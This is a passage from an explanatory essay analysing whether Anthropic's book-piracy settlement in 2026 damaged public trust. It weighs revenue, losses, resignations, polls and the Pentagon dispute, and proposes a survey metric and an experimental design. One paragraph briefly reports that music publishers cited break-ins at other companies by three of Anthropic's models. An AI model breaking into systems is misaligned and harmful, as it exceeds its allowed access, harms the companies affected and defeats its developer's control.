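Anthropic's growth did slow in the third quarter of 2026. Revenue rose by 45% during the quarter, which Mowshowitz considered disappointing for the company. He attributes the slowdown to unpopular Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and customers' worries about how long Anthropic keeps their data when they use Fable. He also mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer. None of these explanations involves pirated books. Anthropic said it kept the data to protect Fable's guardrails, so a safety measure may have lost it some business.

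Anthropic's reported losses are also easy to misread as a sign of trouble, when much of the total arose because investors thought the company was worth more. Stan puts the losses at $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 and says that much of this came from a one-off charge. Mowshowitz explains a loss of about $80 billion as an accounting effect of Anthropic's rising share value.

Resignations are a more promising source of evidence, since researchers who join a company for its mission may leave if they stop believing in it. But the best-known departures, Jan Leike's from OpenAI and Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic, were over safety, so they don't show what staff thought about book piracy. Many employees also had shares that were quickly rising in value, so some who disapproved of the piracy may have had a strong reason to stay.

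Public opinion is difficult to use because surveys often ask about AI in general. WNYC mentions recent polls in which Americans were wary of AI's effect on daily life, but a person can be wary of the technology and still trust one developer more than another. A useful survey would ask about named companies before and after a scandal. Researchers could then calculate

extra penalty = (B₀ − B₁) − (N₀ − N₁)

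where B₀ and B₁ are trust in the safety-branded developer before and after, and N₀ and N₁ are the same figures for a developer without the brand.

If trust in the first company falls from 60% to 52% and trust in the second falls from 40% to 35%, the first company loses 3 percentage points more. But both companies have lost about an eighth of the people who trusted them, so the difference could just mean that a well-liked company has more trust to lose. Researchers would need to choose between comparing percentage points and comparing proportions before they saw the results.

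### Other events in the same months

Even a good survey about Anthropic in 2026 would be hard to interpret, because the company was in the news for many other reasons. In February, during its dispute with the Pentagon, President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using its technology. The Pentagon also carried out its threat to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic's refusal to back down may have won it admirers, and the label gave some customers a reason to switch to another developer.

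That dispute lasted through the final stage of the authors' case. Nolan reports that a federal court largely sided with Anthropic in August, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. But in September a divided appeals court upheld the label. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however it ended. A poll taken in August or September would have reflected reactions to both the dispute and the book settlement, which received final approval in July.

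Other events involved safety. Anthropic weakened a safety pledge early in the year, and in June the White House forced it to withdraw its flagship models, as Stan describes in a timeline of the period. By late August, music publishers were also citing break-ins at other companies by three of Anthropic's models. Any of these events could have reduced people's trust in Anthropic by the autumn. The break-ins bear directly on its promise to control its models, so they are a far more obvious explanation for doubts about its safety work than the books it downloaded in 2021 and 2022.

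These events could bias a comparison in either direction. The fight with the Pentagon may have hidden real damage to Anthropic's reputation from the piracy if it made people like the company more. If the break-ins made people trust Anthropic less, an analyst could mistakenly attribute that loss of trust to the piracy. Comparing Anthropic with Meta only partly solves this problem, because Meta had its own products and controversies, and people had formed opinions of it long before it trained an AI model.

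### An experiment that could separate them

An experiment avoids these problems because researchers control what participants know. But none of the experiments by Gistri, Chen, Koch and their colleagues tested whether a claim to be careful with AI changes how people judge a copyright scandal.

Researchers could adapt the same method by inventing two AI developers that differ only in whether they market themselves on safety. Some participants would read that the developer had pirated books, some that it had skipped a promised safety test, and some nothing about misconduct. Under the domain-match hypothesis, the safety-branded developer should lose more trust than the other for skipping the test, but the same amount, or perhaps less, for the piracy. If people take a safety brand as a promise of good character, the safety-branded developer should lose more trust in both cases.

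The researchers should ask participants separately whether they trust the developer to respect authors and whether they believe its safety tests. The answers would show whether the piracy reduces trust only in how the developer treats authors or also makes participants doubt the tests, as critics such as the music publishers encourage them to do.

Such a study would need about 780 people in each of its four groups, or more than 3,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra penalty of 0.2 standard deviations for piracy. Gistri and colleagues' first study had 129 participants. A smaller experiment could detect a large backlash but would probably miss a modest penalty, which Anthropic's rising revenue and share price could also be masking.
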